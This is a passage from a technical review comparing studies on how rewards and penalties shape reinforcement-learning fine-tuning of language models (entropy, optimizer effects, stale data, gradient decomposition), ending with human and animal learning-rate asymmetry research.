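The two studies partly agree on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only model they both used. Failure-only training helped the model in both studies, but Tang and colleagues found that the resulting pass@32 only matched that of DAPO, which trains on successes and failures together. Zhu and colleagues had emphasized the gain over the untrained model, which is an easier comparison.

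Tang and colleagues trained all three of their models with nearly the same recipe, so the differences in results probably come from the models themselves. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on a lot of reasoning data before reinforcement learning began, and Zhu and colleagues' Qwen3-4B already had its thinking mode. Qwen3-8B-Base had fewer good alternatives when penalties removed its first choices. But this can't be the full explanation, because the DeepSeek model had also learned to reason from earlier training, and training on only one kind of feedback harmed it too.

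The two studies also used different training recipes. Zhu and colleagues took four gradient steps on each batch of responses and added a small entropy bonus. Tang and colleagues took 16 gradient steps per batch, without the bonus, and trained for 300 steps. If each of those 300 steps covered a full batch, that is 4,800 gradient steps, far more than the hundreds after which Zhu and colleagues saw failure-only training decline. The problem sets also differed, and Tang and colleagues describe MATH as a simple one. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

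### How much weight to give failures

Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both rewarded and penalized responses while multiplying the advantages of one kind by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Putting more weight on rewards made training reward rise faster and produced shorter responses with lower entropy, while putting more weight on penalties had the opposite effects. The ratio of the two weights mattered much more than their overall size. Doubling the weight on rewards gave similar training curves to halving the weight on penalties, as one would expect from Adam, which largely ignores the overall scale of the gradient. A positive-to-negative ratio of 0.5 worked best on the validation problems.

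This ratio isn't directly comparable to Zhu and colleagues' 0.1, because the two numbers multiply different things. Tang and colleagues scale advantages, whose positive and negative totals balance before scaling, so a ratio of 0.5 gives failures twice the total weight of successes. Zhu and colleagues scale raw rewards of +1 and −1, so the totals depend on how often the model succeeds. At a success rate of 50%, failures have ten times the total weight of successes, and at 91% the totals are equal. If we take the MATH test scores as a guide to the success rate in training, failures had about six times the total weight of successes at the start and three times at the end.

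Tang and colleagues' benchmarks also support giving failures some extra weight. There, Zhu and colleagues' weighting beat DAPO on all three models, with average scores of 37.4 against 36.3, 45.3 against 44.1 and 60.9 against 60.1. The gains are small, and each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks, which can hide a later decline. Both groups found that extra weight on failures helped, but they disagree about removing successes altogether.

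The effect of a reward or penalty on entropy also depends on which tokens it reaches. When Tang and colleagues increased the weight on only the most or least likely 20% of tokens, they found this pattern:

| | Unlikely tokens | Likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Larger rewards | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |
| Larger penalties | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |

The earlier three-token example predicts the left column. Tang and colleagues used this pattern to design a method that initially doubles the rewards on unlikely tokens and the penalties on likely ones, then returns both to normal over 200 steps. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the method raised the average on three mathematics benchmarks from 48.3 to 53.2. Either change alone raised it to 50.8, so larger rewards helped as much as larger penalties when each was applied to tokens where it raised entropy.

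### The same ratio on every problem

Moving the baseline is a poor way to test the balance between rewards and penalties, because it changes the balance by different amounts on different problems. With rewards of 1 and 0, raising the baseline by 0.1 reduces the ratio of positive to negative gradient mass from 1 to 0.67 on a problem the model solves half the time, and to 0 on a problem it solves 90% of the time. Decugis and colleagues instead divide every negative advantage by a constant $\delta$, which makes the ratio equal to $\delta$ on every problem. This controls for difficulty better than earlier methods, but not perfectly, because heavier penalties still enlarge the update most on problems the model usually solves.

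They first trained Qwen 2.5 7B on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning on competitive programming problems, where an answer earns a reward if it passes all the tests. With $\delta$ above 1, which favours successes, entropy collapsed. With $\delta$ below 1, which favours failures, it rose. The scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and on AIME 2024 were:

| Training | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@100 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@100 |
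|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 32.6 | 78.1 |
| Balanced ($\delta = 1$) | 37.4 | 62.5 | 37.9 | 81.4 |
| Penalties doubled ($\delta = 0.5$) | 35.7 | 60.5 | 43.1 | 79.2 |

The differences at pass@1 are about the size of the reported standard deviations or smaller. At pass@100, doubling the penalties lowered the LiveCodeBench score by two points, while the reported standard deviations are only 0.1 and 0.2. So the extra weight on failures raised entropy without preserving diversity, which conflicts with the pattern Zhu and colleagues found. Across their methods, Decugis and colleagues found that higher entropy went with less diverse output. Entropy can rise because a model has several good approaches or because it has become more likely to produce nonsense.

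They recommend starting with a balance of rewards and penalties and favouring penalties only if entropy collapses. Their scheduler, FADE, does this by multiplying penalties by up to 3.3 when entropy drops below a target. A model trained with FADE scored 40.7 at pass@1 and 68.2 at pass@100 on LiveCodeBench, but FADE also shifts training towards harder problems, so the gain may not come from the balance.

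The failure-weighted runs used a $\delta$ of 0.3 or 0.5 at 7 billion parameters and 0.8 at 32 billion, which multiplies penalties by 3.3, 2 and 1.25 respectively. Decugis and colleagues explain that a small model's correct solutions rely on a few brittle patterns, so rewarding them speeds up collapse. In support, they found that the hidden embeddings of correct responses were 2.4 to 4.4 times as correlated as those of failed ones. The evidence for a trend with model size is weak because the two models come from different families and trained under different length limits, and the benchmark tables include no score for failure-weighted training at 32 billion parameters.

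### How Adam lifts tokens that were never sampled

On fresh data, changing $\delta$ lengthens or shortens the average update on a problem without changing its direction. Decugis and colleagues conclude that the change in entropy must come from the optimizer. (Their responses could be up to 30 steps old, so stale data may also contribute.)

Their explanation is the effect on unsampled tokens mentioned earlier, which they derive as follows. Let $m$ be the sum of the advantages over all tokens in the batch and $\bar h$ the average hidden embedding. The gradient for the unembedding vector of an unsampled token $j$, in the direction that increases the objective, is approximately

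$$-\,m\,\pi_j\,\bar h ,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the token's probability. When penalties outweigh rewards, $m$ is negative and the token's logit rises. Under plain gradient descent, a token with probability one in a billion would hardly move.

The usual size by which Adam divides the gradient also contains the factor $\pi_j$, which cancels. With learning rate $\eta$, the step becomes

$$\Delta W_j \approx -\,\eta\,\text{sign}(m)\,\text{sign}(\bar h) ,$$

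which is the same for every unsampled token, however unlikely. Suppose that the learning rate is one millionth and that $\bar h$ has 3,584 coordinates with an average magnitude of 1. Each step then raises the logit of every unsampled token by about 0.0036. After 1,000 such steps the rise is 3.6, which multiplies the token's odds against the sampled tokens by 36. If all these tokens together began with 0.1% of the probability, they would end with about 3.5%, enough to put a stray token in almost every sentence. This may be how failure-only training produced garbled text in Tang and colleagues' experiment, which also used a version of Adam.

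The weights of the trained models fit this account. In failure-weighted runs at 7 billion parameters, the output layer accounted for 88% to 97% of the total change in weights, compared with under 10% in balanced runs. Over 99.9% of tokens moved together in the main direction of that change, including Thai and Arabic tokens that had no role in the programming problems. At 32 billion parameters, the output layer's share was only 4% with failure weighting, compared with 0.7% in a balanced run. The larger model also had milder penalties, so its size may not explain the smaller share.

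The derivation is exact only for a simplified Adam with no memory of earlier steps, and it predicts the direction of the entropy change but not its size. It also doesn't fully explain Zhu and colleagues' results. In the simplified version, only the sign of $m$ matters. When successes are given a tenth of their usual weight, $m$ stays negative until the model answers 91% of problems correctly. Until then, unsampled tokens should rise as fast as under failure-only training, but only the failure-only model declined.

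### Whether the age of the data explains the disagreement

Arnal and colleagues recommend the opposite tilt. Their asymmetric REINFORCE lowers the baseline, which favours successes, and they argue that training on fresh responses can safely use both kinds of feedback while training on old ones should lean towards rewards. The shift of 0.1 that stabilized their Llama runs was a mild tilt. With rewards of 1 and −1 and half the answers correct, a success has an advantage of 1.1 and a failure −0.9. (Decugis and colleagues list the method as favouring failures, with the offset added to the baseline, but Yao and colleagues also describe it as lowering the baseline.)

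*ASymPO* (2026) offers one reason why old responses might upset the balance between positive and negative feedback. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but each one multiplies a log-probability that depends on the current model. Suppose a success and a failure have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 and average token log-probabilities of −0.3 and −1.2. Their loss terms then have sizes 0.15 and 0.6. The size of a loss term is not the size of its gradient, but less likely tokens tend to have larger gradients, so the failure would probably still have the larger effect.

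If stale data were the main reason for the disagreement, the preferred weight on failures should shrink as responses get older. Dividing the total weight on failures by the total weight on successes puts the recommendations on a common scale:

| Study | Age of responses | Failure weight ÷ success weight |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Up to 4 gradient steps per batch | About 3 to 6 |
| Tang and colleagues | Up to 16 gradient steps per batch | 2 |
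| Decugis and colleagues, 7B | Up to 30 steps | 2 to 3.3 |
| Decugis and colleagues, 32B | Up to 30 steps | 1.25 |
| Arnal and colleagues | Up to 250 steps | About 0.8 when half the answers are correct |

The order roughly fits, but the two rows for Decugis and colleagues have the same maximum age and different weights, so age is not the only factor. Clipping is a likely candidate, because the first three studies clip their updates, which stops penalties on tokens that have already become much less likely, and asymmetric REINFORCE has no such limit. The amount of data in a step also differs between studies. None of these groups tested the explanation directly by varying the age of the responses and the weight on failures together in the same model.

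Evidence also suggests that stale data causes problems unrelated to the sign of the feedback. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, argue that the usual probability ratio corrects each token but does not account for how unlikely the preceding text has become. They multiply each token's ratio by the smallest ratio earlier in the response, for successes and failures alike, which stabilized training on stale data.

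Even fresh responses are slightly off-policy, because the software that generates them and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that training on failures widens this gap and that heavier penalties widen it further. Extra weight on failures can thus make the data more off-policy, and Arnal and colleagues advise against that extra weight when data is off-policy.

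### Checkable answers and safety training

All these experiments use mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers, and none measures refusal. Zhu and colleagues warn that their division of responses into successes and failures is less clear when a reward model supplies the scores, as it often does in safety training, because the same response can score above the baseline in one batch and below it in another.

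Diversity also has a different value in safety training. A mathematics model benefits from keeping many approaches available, because one correct answer in 256 attempts counts as a success. For a harmful request, the corresponding measure is the chance that the model complies at least once. A model that complies 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent attempts. Failure-only training looks best on mathematics partly because it preserves unlikely responses, but when the model should refuse, some of those responses may comply with the request.

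## Measurements taken inside ordinary training runs

Researchers can record what each kind of feedback contributes during training without changing the objective. Removing or reweighting one kind changes the run under study, because the model soon writes different responses and receives different feedback on them. The gradient of the loss is a sum over samples, so it splits exactly into a part from rewarded samples and a part from penalized ones. The simplest measurements are the number of tokens in each group and their share of the loss. More demanding measurements track the two gradients and their effect on particular responses.

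### Penalized tokens are the majority

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO and sorted the tokens by the sign of their advantage. Tokens with positive advantage were fewer and contributed less to the loss than tokens with negative advantage. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the model writing longer responses to hard problems, which adds tokens to the failed responses, and to its failing more often early in training.

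The second reason explains the number of penalized tokens better than it explains their weight in the loss. Suppose two of eight answers are right and 2,000 tokens long, while six are wrong and 6,000 tokens long. Penalized tokens then make up 90% of the total. The advantage is +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, so if every token counts equally, the wrong answers have 75% of the weight in the loss. If all eight answers were equally long, the wrong ones would still have 75% of the tokens but only half the weight, because the baseline gives the rarer right answers a larger advantage. A high failure rate therefore can't unbalance the loss by itself, though a difference in length can.

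The same experiments varied the age of the responses. Training on fresh responses stayed stable. With staler responses, entropy fell faster, clipping blocked updates from more tokens, and training became unstable, sometimes collapsing suddenly. Xi and colleagues blame the excess of penalties, and suggest that very unlikely penalized tokens make gradients explode because their log-probability has no lower limit. But a token's gradient with respect to the logits is bounded, so the greater danger is probably repeated penalties on old data. These runs varied staleness, not the share of penalties, so they can't show which of the two caused the collapse.

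A further experiment changed the clipping limits one at a time. Raising the upper limit, which lets training reward more of the unlikely tokens, improved performance and countered the fall in entropy. Loosening the lower limit, which lets training penalize more of them, reduced performance and made entropy collapse faster. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that rewards on unlikely tokens raise entropy and penalties on them lower it. Since the limits mostly affect unlikely tokens, the experiment provides little evidence about rewards and penalties on likely ones.

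Xi and colleagues built BAPO on these measurements. It adjusts both limits for each batch until rewarded tokens supply at least 40% of the loss. Their own 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.8 on AIME 2024 and 62.5 on AIME 2025 when trained with BAPO, compared with 69.2 and 59.2 with GRPO. BAPO also changes the entropy and the choice of tokens, so the gain can't be attributed to the share of the loss alone.

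Averages can also hide a few extreme tokens. *Rewards as Labels* (2026) argues that, under GRPO, several penalized samples can dominate a group's gradient when their relative log-probability has become very large. It also describes a slight weakening of rewards. About 5% of rewarded tokens had become less likely, and their weight had dropped only to about 0.98.

### Unequal loss scales in asynchronous training

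Asynchronous systems keep generating responses while the model trains, so the data are always somewhat old. *ASymPO* examines a loss for such systems that uses only the current model's probabilities, without ratios or clipping. If $A_g$ is the advantage of response $g$ and $S_g$ is its average token log-probability with the sign reversed, the loss for a group of $G$ responses is

$$L = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g A_g S_g .$$

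The advantages sum to zero, but the loss may not. In the earlier example, a success and a failure had advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 and scales of 0.3 and 1.2. *ASymPO* reports such differences in its own training system and argues that stale failures come to dominate the loss. Clipping would normally limit this, because a response's average log-probability can't move by more than about 0.22 while every token's ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

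The proposed correction divides each response's loss by its own scale and treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. Each response's loss term then equals its advantage, and the total is exactly zero at every step. The model still learns because a loss can have a large gradient even when its value is zero.

This correction also shows that loss shares can be misleading. In the uncorrected loss, the gradients of the two log-probabilities each have a weight of 0.5, because $S_g$ affects the value of the loss but doesn't multiply the gradient. After the correction, the weights are 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for the success and 0.5/1.2 = 0.42 for the failure. Equalizing the loss terms therefore gives the success four times the gradient weight of the failure. Unlikely tokens tend to have longer gradients, so part of this tilt towards rewards may offset a real difference in gradient length.

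*ASymPO* compares this method with a simpler one that multiplies every penalty by 0.2. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Loss | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Penalties × 0.2 | 36.41 | 29.61 | 45.45 |
| Divided by scale | 36.98 | 31.70 | 45.07 |
| GRPO with clipping | 37.45 | 30.84 | 45.52 |

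Both corrections weaken the penalties on unlikely failures, and both prevented collapse. The fixed factor worked nearly as well as exact balance, which suggests reducing the penalties mattered more than achieving exact balance. Penalties were still useful, since *ASymPO* reports weak performance when training ignores the failures altogether.

### Why a larger share need not mean a larger effect

Gradients within the rewarded or penalized part of an update can cancel each other. This is why, in the earlier example of a model that succeeds 25% of the time, penalties had half the total weight but supplied only a quarter of the average update. The average gradient among the model's failures is a third as long as the average among its successes. Penalized tokens may therefore contribute their smallest share of the average change early in training, when they are most numerous.

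Gradient measurements, unlike loss measurements, account for this cancellation. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* split the gradient by the sign of the advantage and found that the two parts were similar in length, at 122% and 92% of the full gradient. The negative-advantage part was closer in direction to the full gradient, at an average angle of 28.0°, compared with 40.5° for the positive-advantage part. The paper concludes that correcting errors often steers training more than reinforcing successes does.

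These angles compare the main directions of each layer's gradient matrix, and a matrix and its negative have the same main directions. A small angle therefore shows that the penalized part and the full update involve similar directions, but not that they push the same way along those directions. The paper treats the angles as diagnostic evidence, not as a theoretical result.

Even a large gradient in the right direction may improve a model little. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models on several tasks together. Simple arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those of the other mathematics tasks, but after the first half of training it showed the smallest gains in reward. When the researchers sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. Within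 a single task, larger gradients tended to accompany larger gains. The study compares tasks, but the same caution applies when comparing gradients from rewards and penalties.

### Endpoint probing

To connect a gradient with behaviour, a researcher has to choose some behaviour and ask whether the gradient moves the model towards it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, use the responses that the model gives at the end of training. They call these responses endpoints. The endpoint loss is

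$$L_{\text{end}}(\theta) = -\,\text{average of } \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{end}} \mid x') ,$$

where $x'$ is a prompt outside the training data and $y_{\text{end}}$ is the final model's response to it. At each saved checkpoint, they compute

$$\delta = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L ,$$

where $L$ is the training loss or only its rewarded or penalized part. If $\delta$ is positive, a small gradient step on that part makes the endpoints more likely. The scores of the two parts add up to the score of the whole.

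Suppose the model has two parameters and the endpoint gradient is (2, 1). If the rewarded part has gradient (3, −1) and the penalized part has gradient (−3, 2), their scores, which are dot products with the endpoint gradient, are +5 and −4, so the whole objective scores +1. The penalized gradient is longer, but the whole step still moves slightly towards the endpoints.

The score is a first-order approximation, so Wang and colleagues checked it by taking one gradient step on a copy of the model and measuring the change in endpoint loss. For DPO on Qwen3-1.7B and PPO on Pythia-2.8B, the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes across checkpoints was close to 1. The possible error grows with the square of the learning rate, so a score near zero may have the wrong sign. The check also used a plain gradient step, while the training runs used AdamW, whose steps can point in a different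 direction.

The results differ between training methods:

| Training | Rewarded part | Penalized part | Whole objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | None | Towards endpoints | Towards |
| DPO, familiar prompts | Towards | No clear effect | Towards |
| DPO, related new prompts, early | Towards | Away | Towards |
| DPO, related new prompts, late | Away | Towards | Towards |
| PPO | Towards | Away | Near zero, slightly away |
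| GRPO | Towards | Away | Usually fluctuates around zero |

The penalty-only runs used negative preference optimization, a method for making a model forget given responses, on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Scores were positive at every checkpoint. Some agreement is expected because penalties alone produced the final model, but the scores also show that the penalties pushed in a fairly consistent direction. In the larger model, this alignment weakened towards the end, so it might not last through longer training.

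For DPO, the familiar prompts came from the training dataset, UltraFeedback, but the model had not trained on those particular prompts. The rewards had the larger effect on them. The related new prompts came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogues, and on these the rewards and penalties swapped roles during training. In Qwen3-1.7B the swap happened between steps 120 and 150, and it remained when Wang and colleagues sampled the endpoints at random instead of taking the most likely token each time. In Pythia-2.8B, the penalties still opposed the endpoints around step 3,000, but by step 6,000 the rewards opposed them instead. A study that probed only one checkpoint, or only familiar prompts, could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about which kind of feedback shapes the model.

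In PPO, both parts had sizeable gradients, and the total was low because they offset each other. The parts had the same opposing signs under GRPO on function calling, retail customer service and mathematics, although the total stayed positive on mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalties keep the model exploring other responses, but they note that the scores don't show whether it finds better ones.

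The PPO total is puzzling because the model did reach its endpoints. If nearly every measured step moved it slightly away from them, something outside the measurement must have moved it closer. Possible causes include AdamW's rescaling, the steps between checkpoints, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which the split leaves out.

The opposition between the two parts also conflicts with the ideal case, in which both parts of the average update to a prompt point the same way. The difference may come from how the runs sampled responses. The PPO runs excluded the least likely tokens, and the mathematics run used a low temperature, which favours likely tokens. Rewarding such samples sharpens the model's distribution and penalizing them flattens it, while the endpoints consist of the most likely tokens. Sampling can't be the full explanation, because the function-calling run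 showed the same opposition at the ordinary temperature of 1.

Fresh data alone do not produce the PPO pattern. When Wang and colleagues ran DPO on newly generated pairs, the positive and negative parts swapped roles much as they had on fixed pairs. In another run, a stronger teacher model scored each token that the student model wrote. The penalties moved towards the endpoints throughout, while the rewards moved away from them near the end. The training objective therefore seems to matter as well as the source of the responses, though each of these two results comes from a single run.

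### Testing a record by removing part of the update

Wang and colleagues removed the penalties from the early phase of DPO and, in a separate test, the rewards from the late phase. Each part opposed the endpoints on new prompts during the phase from which it was removed. Removing it still lowered the rate at which a judge model preferred the answers, so the opposing part seemed to help.

Their improved version of DPO complicates this reading. On Qwen3-1.7B, the selected schedule uses only rewards for the first 100 steps, then shifts gradually until it uses only penalties from step 200. It removes the opposing part in much the same phases as the tests did, yet it beat standard DPO. Other schedules of this kind reached win rates of 84% to 88%, compared with 72% for standard DPO. A drop in performance partway through training may therefore not last to the end. However, the win rates are not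 adjusted for answer length, which can influence a judge. The evidence for GRPO is weaker, because the schedule selected for function calling reduces penalties by at most 0.1%, too little to plausibly explain the reported gain.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, report the clearest link between penalized tokens and training collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 1,024 updates on each batch of responses. With the usual clipping limits, training was stable but levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model improved faster and then collapsed. In the collapsed runs, penalized tokens became far less likely than when the model had generated them. In the stable runs, the average ratio of their current probability to their probability at generation stayed close to 1.

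This record suggests that the tokens with the lowest ratios cause the collapse. To test this, Tian and colleagues marked every penalized token whose probability had dropped below a ten-thousandth of its original value, and removed different parts of the affected responses from the update:

| Removed from the update | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| Only the marked tokens | Collapse |
| Unmarked tokens after the first marked one | Stable |
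| All tokens after the first marked one | Stable |
| The whole response | Stable |

The marked tokens contribute little to the update, because the tiny ratio also multiplies their gradient. The damage comes from later tokens that have ordinary ratios but follow text the current model would almost never write. Lei and colleagues' correction addresses this gap in GRPO's token-by-token ratios. Tian and colleagues removed only penalized tokens, so their test shows that penalties on stale text can cause collapse, but they didn't compare these penalties with rewards on equally stale text.

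## Experiments on people, animals and language models choosing between options

Because researchers can read every number in a language model's gradient, they can split it into a rewarded part and a penalized part. Psychologists can't do this with a person or a rat, so they infer the effects of good and bad outcomes from a long series of choices, usually by fitting a model with a separate learning rate for each kind of outcome. More recently, researchers have given language models the same tasks, with the results of earlier choices written into the prompt.

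### Separate rates for good and bad surprises

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and keeps an estimate $V$ of what each one pays. After a payoff $r$, the prediction error is $\delta = r - V$. The classic Rescorla-Wagner model moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of this error. The version with valence-dependent learning rates uses two fractions:

$$V \leftarrow \begin{cases} V + \alpha^+\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ V + \alpha^-\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

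If the current estimate is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.3 for payoffs above the estimate and 0.1 for payoffs below it, a payoff of 1 raises the estimate to 0.65 and a payoff of 0 lowers it to 0.45.

Unequal rates distort the estimate permanently. Take a machine that pays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. A win exceeds the estimate by $1 - V$ and a loss falls short of it by $V$, so the average change per play is

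$$\alpha^+ p\,(1 - V) \;-\; \alpha^- (1-p)\,V .$$

The estimate stops drifting when this average is zero, which happens at

$$V^* = \frac{\alpha^+ p}{\alpha^+ p + \alpha^-(1-p)} .$$

If a machine pays half the time and the learning rates are 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses, this gives 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. Each win or loss still moves the estimate, but its average stays at 0.75 however long the learner plays.

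The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{V^*}{1-V^*} = \frac{\alpha^+}{\alpha^-} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} .$$

A learner whose positive learning rate is three times its negative one ends up estimating the odds of a win at three times their true value. This long-run estimate depends only on the ratio of the rates. Their absolute size determines how quickly the learner reaches it and how much the estimate fluctuates.

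### Recovering the rates from choices

Nobody observes $V$, so the model also needs a rule that turns estimates into choices. The usual rule is the softmax function, with $cV$ for each machine in place of a token's logit. The number $c$, which psychologists call the inverse temperature, sets how strongly a difference in estimates affects the choice.

Suppose both estimates start at 0.5, $c$ is 5, and the learner plays the first machine and loses. The probability that the learner plays the same machine again is 44% if the negative rate is 0.1 and 22% if it is 0.5. Repeating a choice after a loss is therefore evidence for a low negative rate. The fitting procedure multiplies the probabilities of all the choices and searches for the rates and the inverse temperature that make the observed series most likely.

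A model with two learning rates always fits at least as well as a model with one. Researchers therefore compare models with a score such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter. Lower scores are better. With 96 choices, a second learning rate lowers the BIC only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than about 2.3.

### People learn more from good news about their own choices

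In 2017, Lefebvre and colleagues had people choose between the two options in each of four pairs, whose chances of winning were 25%/25%, 25%/75%, 75%/25% and 75%/75%. Participants were given each pair 24 times and saw only the outcome of the option they chose. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reused this design, and the human data replotted there show a higher learning rate for positive prediction errors than for negative ones.

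*Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) replicated the result and then tested whether people prefer good news in general or only good news about what they chose. Twenty people saw only the outcome of their own choice, and their positive rate was again higher. The bias varied widely. In the more biased half of the group, the difference between the two rates averaged 76% of their sum, which corresponds to a positive rate about seven times the negative one. In the other half, it averaged 11%, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.25.

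Another 20 people also saw what the other option would have paid. They again learned more from good outcomes for the option they had chosen, but more from bad outcomes for the option they had not. The pattern was the same whether the two options were equally good, one was better throughout, or the better one changed halfway.

Averaged over chosen and unchosen options, good news had no advantage at all. The fits to the second group's choices show the same thing:

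| Model | BIC |
|---|---|
| One learning rate | 179.1 |
| One rate for positive errors, one for negative | 180.7 |
| One rate for the chosen option, one for the other | 178.2 |
| Four rates | 162.0 |
| One rate for outcomes that support the choice, one for outcomes that count against it | 155.0 |

A model with separate learning rates for positive and negative feedback did no better than a model with a single rate. The best model used one rate for feedback that confirmed the choice and another for feedback that contradicted it, which is why Palminteri and colleagues call the effect a confirmation bias.

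A larger study by Chambon and colleagues in 2020 found the same reversal for unchosen options. It also included trials in which people watched the result of a choice someone else had fixed in advance. According to Schubert and colleagues, the asymmetry disappeared on those trials. If these fits are right, a good outcome has extra weight only when it confirms the learner's own decision.

Similar results come from tasks without slot machines. In *Sympathetic involvement in time-constrained sequential foraging* (Dundon, Garrett and colleagues, 2020), 20 people played a game in which they captured passing spaceships for fuel. Players should hold out for the best ships in a rich environment and also accept middling ships in a poor one. Those who began in the poor environment captured 83% of its middling ships. Those who came to it from the rich environment captured only 40%, as if they were slow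 to notice that conditions had worsened. Garrett and Daw had found this effect in three earlier experiments with 38 to 40 people each. Outside the laboratory, Villano and colleagues found that university students revised their grade expectations more readily when a result was better than expected than when it was worse (discussed in Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023, *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life*).

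### A habit of repeating can look like optimism

People often repeat a choice regardless of how it turned out. Katahira showed by simulation that this tendency, called perseveration, can produce a positivity bias in the fitted learning rates even when the learner has none.

Suppose, for example, that a learner has an inverse temperature of 5 and starting estimates of 0.5, learns at a rate of 0.3 from both wins and losses, and has a habit that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of repeating the last choice. After a win, the log-odds of repeating are 0.75 from learning plus 0.5 from habit, or 1.25. After a loss, they are −0.75 + 0.5 = −0.25. To fit both numbers, a model with no term for habit needs a positive learning rate of 0.5 and a negative rate of 0.1.

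Habit could also produce the reversal for unchosen options. If the other machine would have won, the learner should switch but often stays out of habit, so the fitted rate for good news about that machine is too low. If it would have lost, learning and habit both favour staying, so the fitted rate for bad news is too high. In the same example, the fitted rates for the unchosen option would be 0.1 for good news and 0.5 for bad, which is the pattern of a confirmation bias. Habit could also explain the result on imposed choices if people repeat only what they chose for themselves, because it would then distort the rates on free choices and leave those on imposed choices equal.

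Direct comparisons of models are better evidence. Palminteri and colleagues fitted a model with a perseveration term to the choices of their second group. Its BIC was 165.2, worse than the confirmation model's 155.0 but much better than the 179.1 of a model with a single learning rate. Habit could explain much of the pattern, but unequal learning rates explained more. Harada (2020), in *Learning From Success or Failure?*, included both perseveration and unequal rates in one model of 113 students' choices in a gambling task. The positive rate was still higher than the negative rate, by 0.15 on average.

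How well such a control works depends on whether it describes the habit correctly. Colas, O'Doherty and Grafton (2024), in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, point out that most studies let a choice depend only on the previous one. In their button-press task, the effects of past actions lasted for several trials and differed between people about as much as learning did. More people tended to alternate than to repeat. Leaving out a tendency to alternate would cause the opposite error. With −0.5 in place of +0.5 in the calculation above, equal learning rates of 0.3 would look like 0.1 for good news and 0.5 for bad.

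### Starting expectations and changing rates

The fitted rates also depend on what the researcher assumes people expect before the first trial. Some studies set this starting estimate to zero and others to the average payoff. Ni, Sun and Li (2023) fitted the starting estimate for each person in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*.

In Ni and colleagues' first experiment, 28 people chose between options with fixed chances of winning or losing money. When the researchers fixed the model's starting point at the midpoint between the two possible payoffs, the positive and negative rates didn't differ significantly. When they fitted the starting point instead, the negative rate was clearly higher, for both gains and losses. The results were the same in all three conditions of a second experiment, in which 30 people faced slowly changing chances. This bias is in the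 opposite direction from the one Palminteri and colleagues reported.

The cause is that people seemed to start with low expectations. On a scale where 0 is no win and 1 is a certain win, the fitted starting point in the first experiment averaged 0.17. Suppose a person starts there and learns from wins and losses at the same rate, 0.3. A first win raises the estimate by 0.3 × 0.83 = 0.25, and a first loss lowers it by 0.3 × 0.17 = 0.05. A researcher who assumes a start of 0.5 calculates both surprises as 0.5, and so needs rates of 0.5 for the win and 0.1 for the loss to explain the changes. This is the same false asymmetry that the habit produced. Simulations by Ni and colleagues confirmed that it persists over a typical number of trials.

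Low expectations, unlike habit, can't explain why Palminteri and colleagues found a higher negative than positive rate for the unchosen option. By the same arithmetic, low expectations would inflate the positive rate there too. The fitted starting points are also open to some doubt. In the second experiment the average for gains was 0.009, which would mean people expected almost never to win. *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* estimated an average only slightly below 0.5 in a different task. A very low starting point makes the first option that gives a reward look much better than the untried one, so the low estimate may partly reflect a habit of repeating choices, which the four models that Ni and colleagues compared leave out.

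Another assumption is that the learning rates stay constant. The 113 students in Harada's study played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which they drew 100 cards from four decks. Two decks always paid \$100 but had a 50% chance of also taking \$250. The other two paid \$50 and had a 50% chance of taking \$50. When Harada let each learning rate rise after large surprises and fall after small ones, the difference between positive and negative rates disappeared. Constant rates described some students better and changing rates described others, so this doesn't refute the bias. But it does show that whether the same people appear biased can depend on whether the model lets the rates change, which has nothing to do with good or bad news.

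Palminteri and colleagues checked that their procedure recovers known learning rates from simulated choices, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.89. This gives some reassurance that noise isn't distorting the estimates, but the test can't detect that the model leaves out habit or assumes the wrong starting point if the simulated learners were built the same way.

### Risk, animals and dopamine

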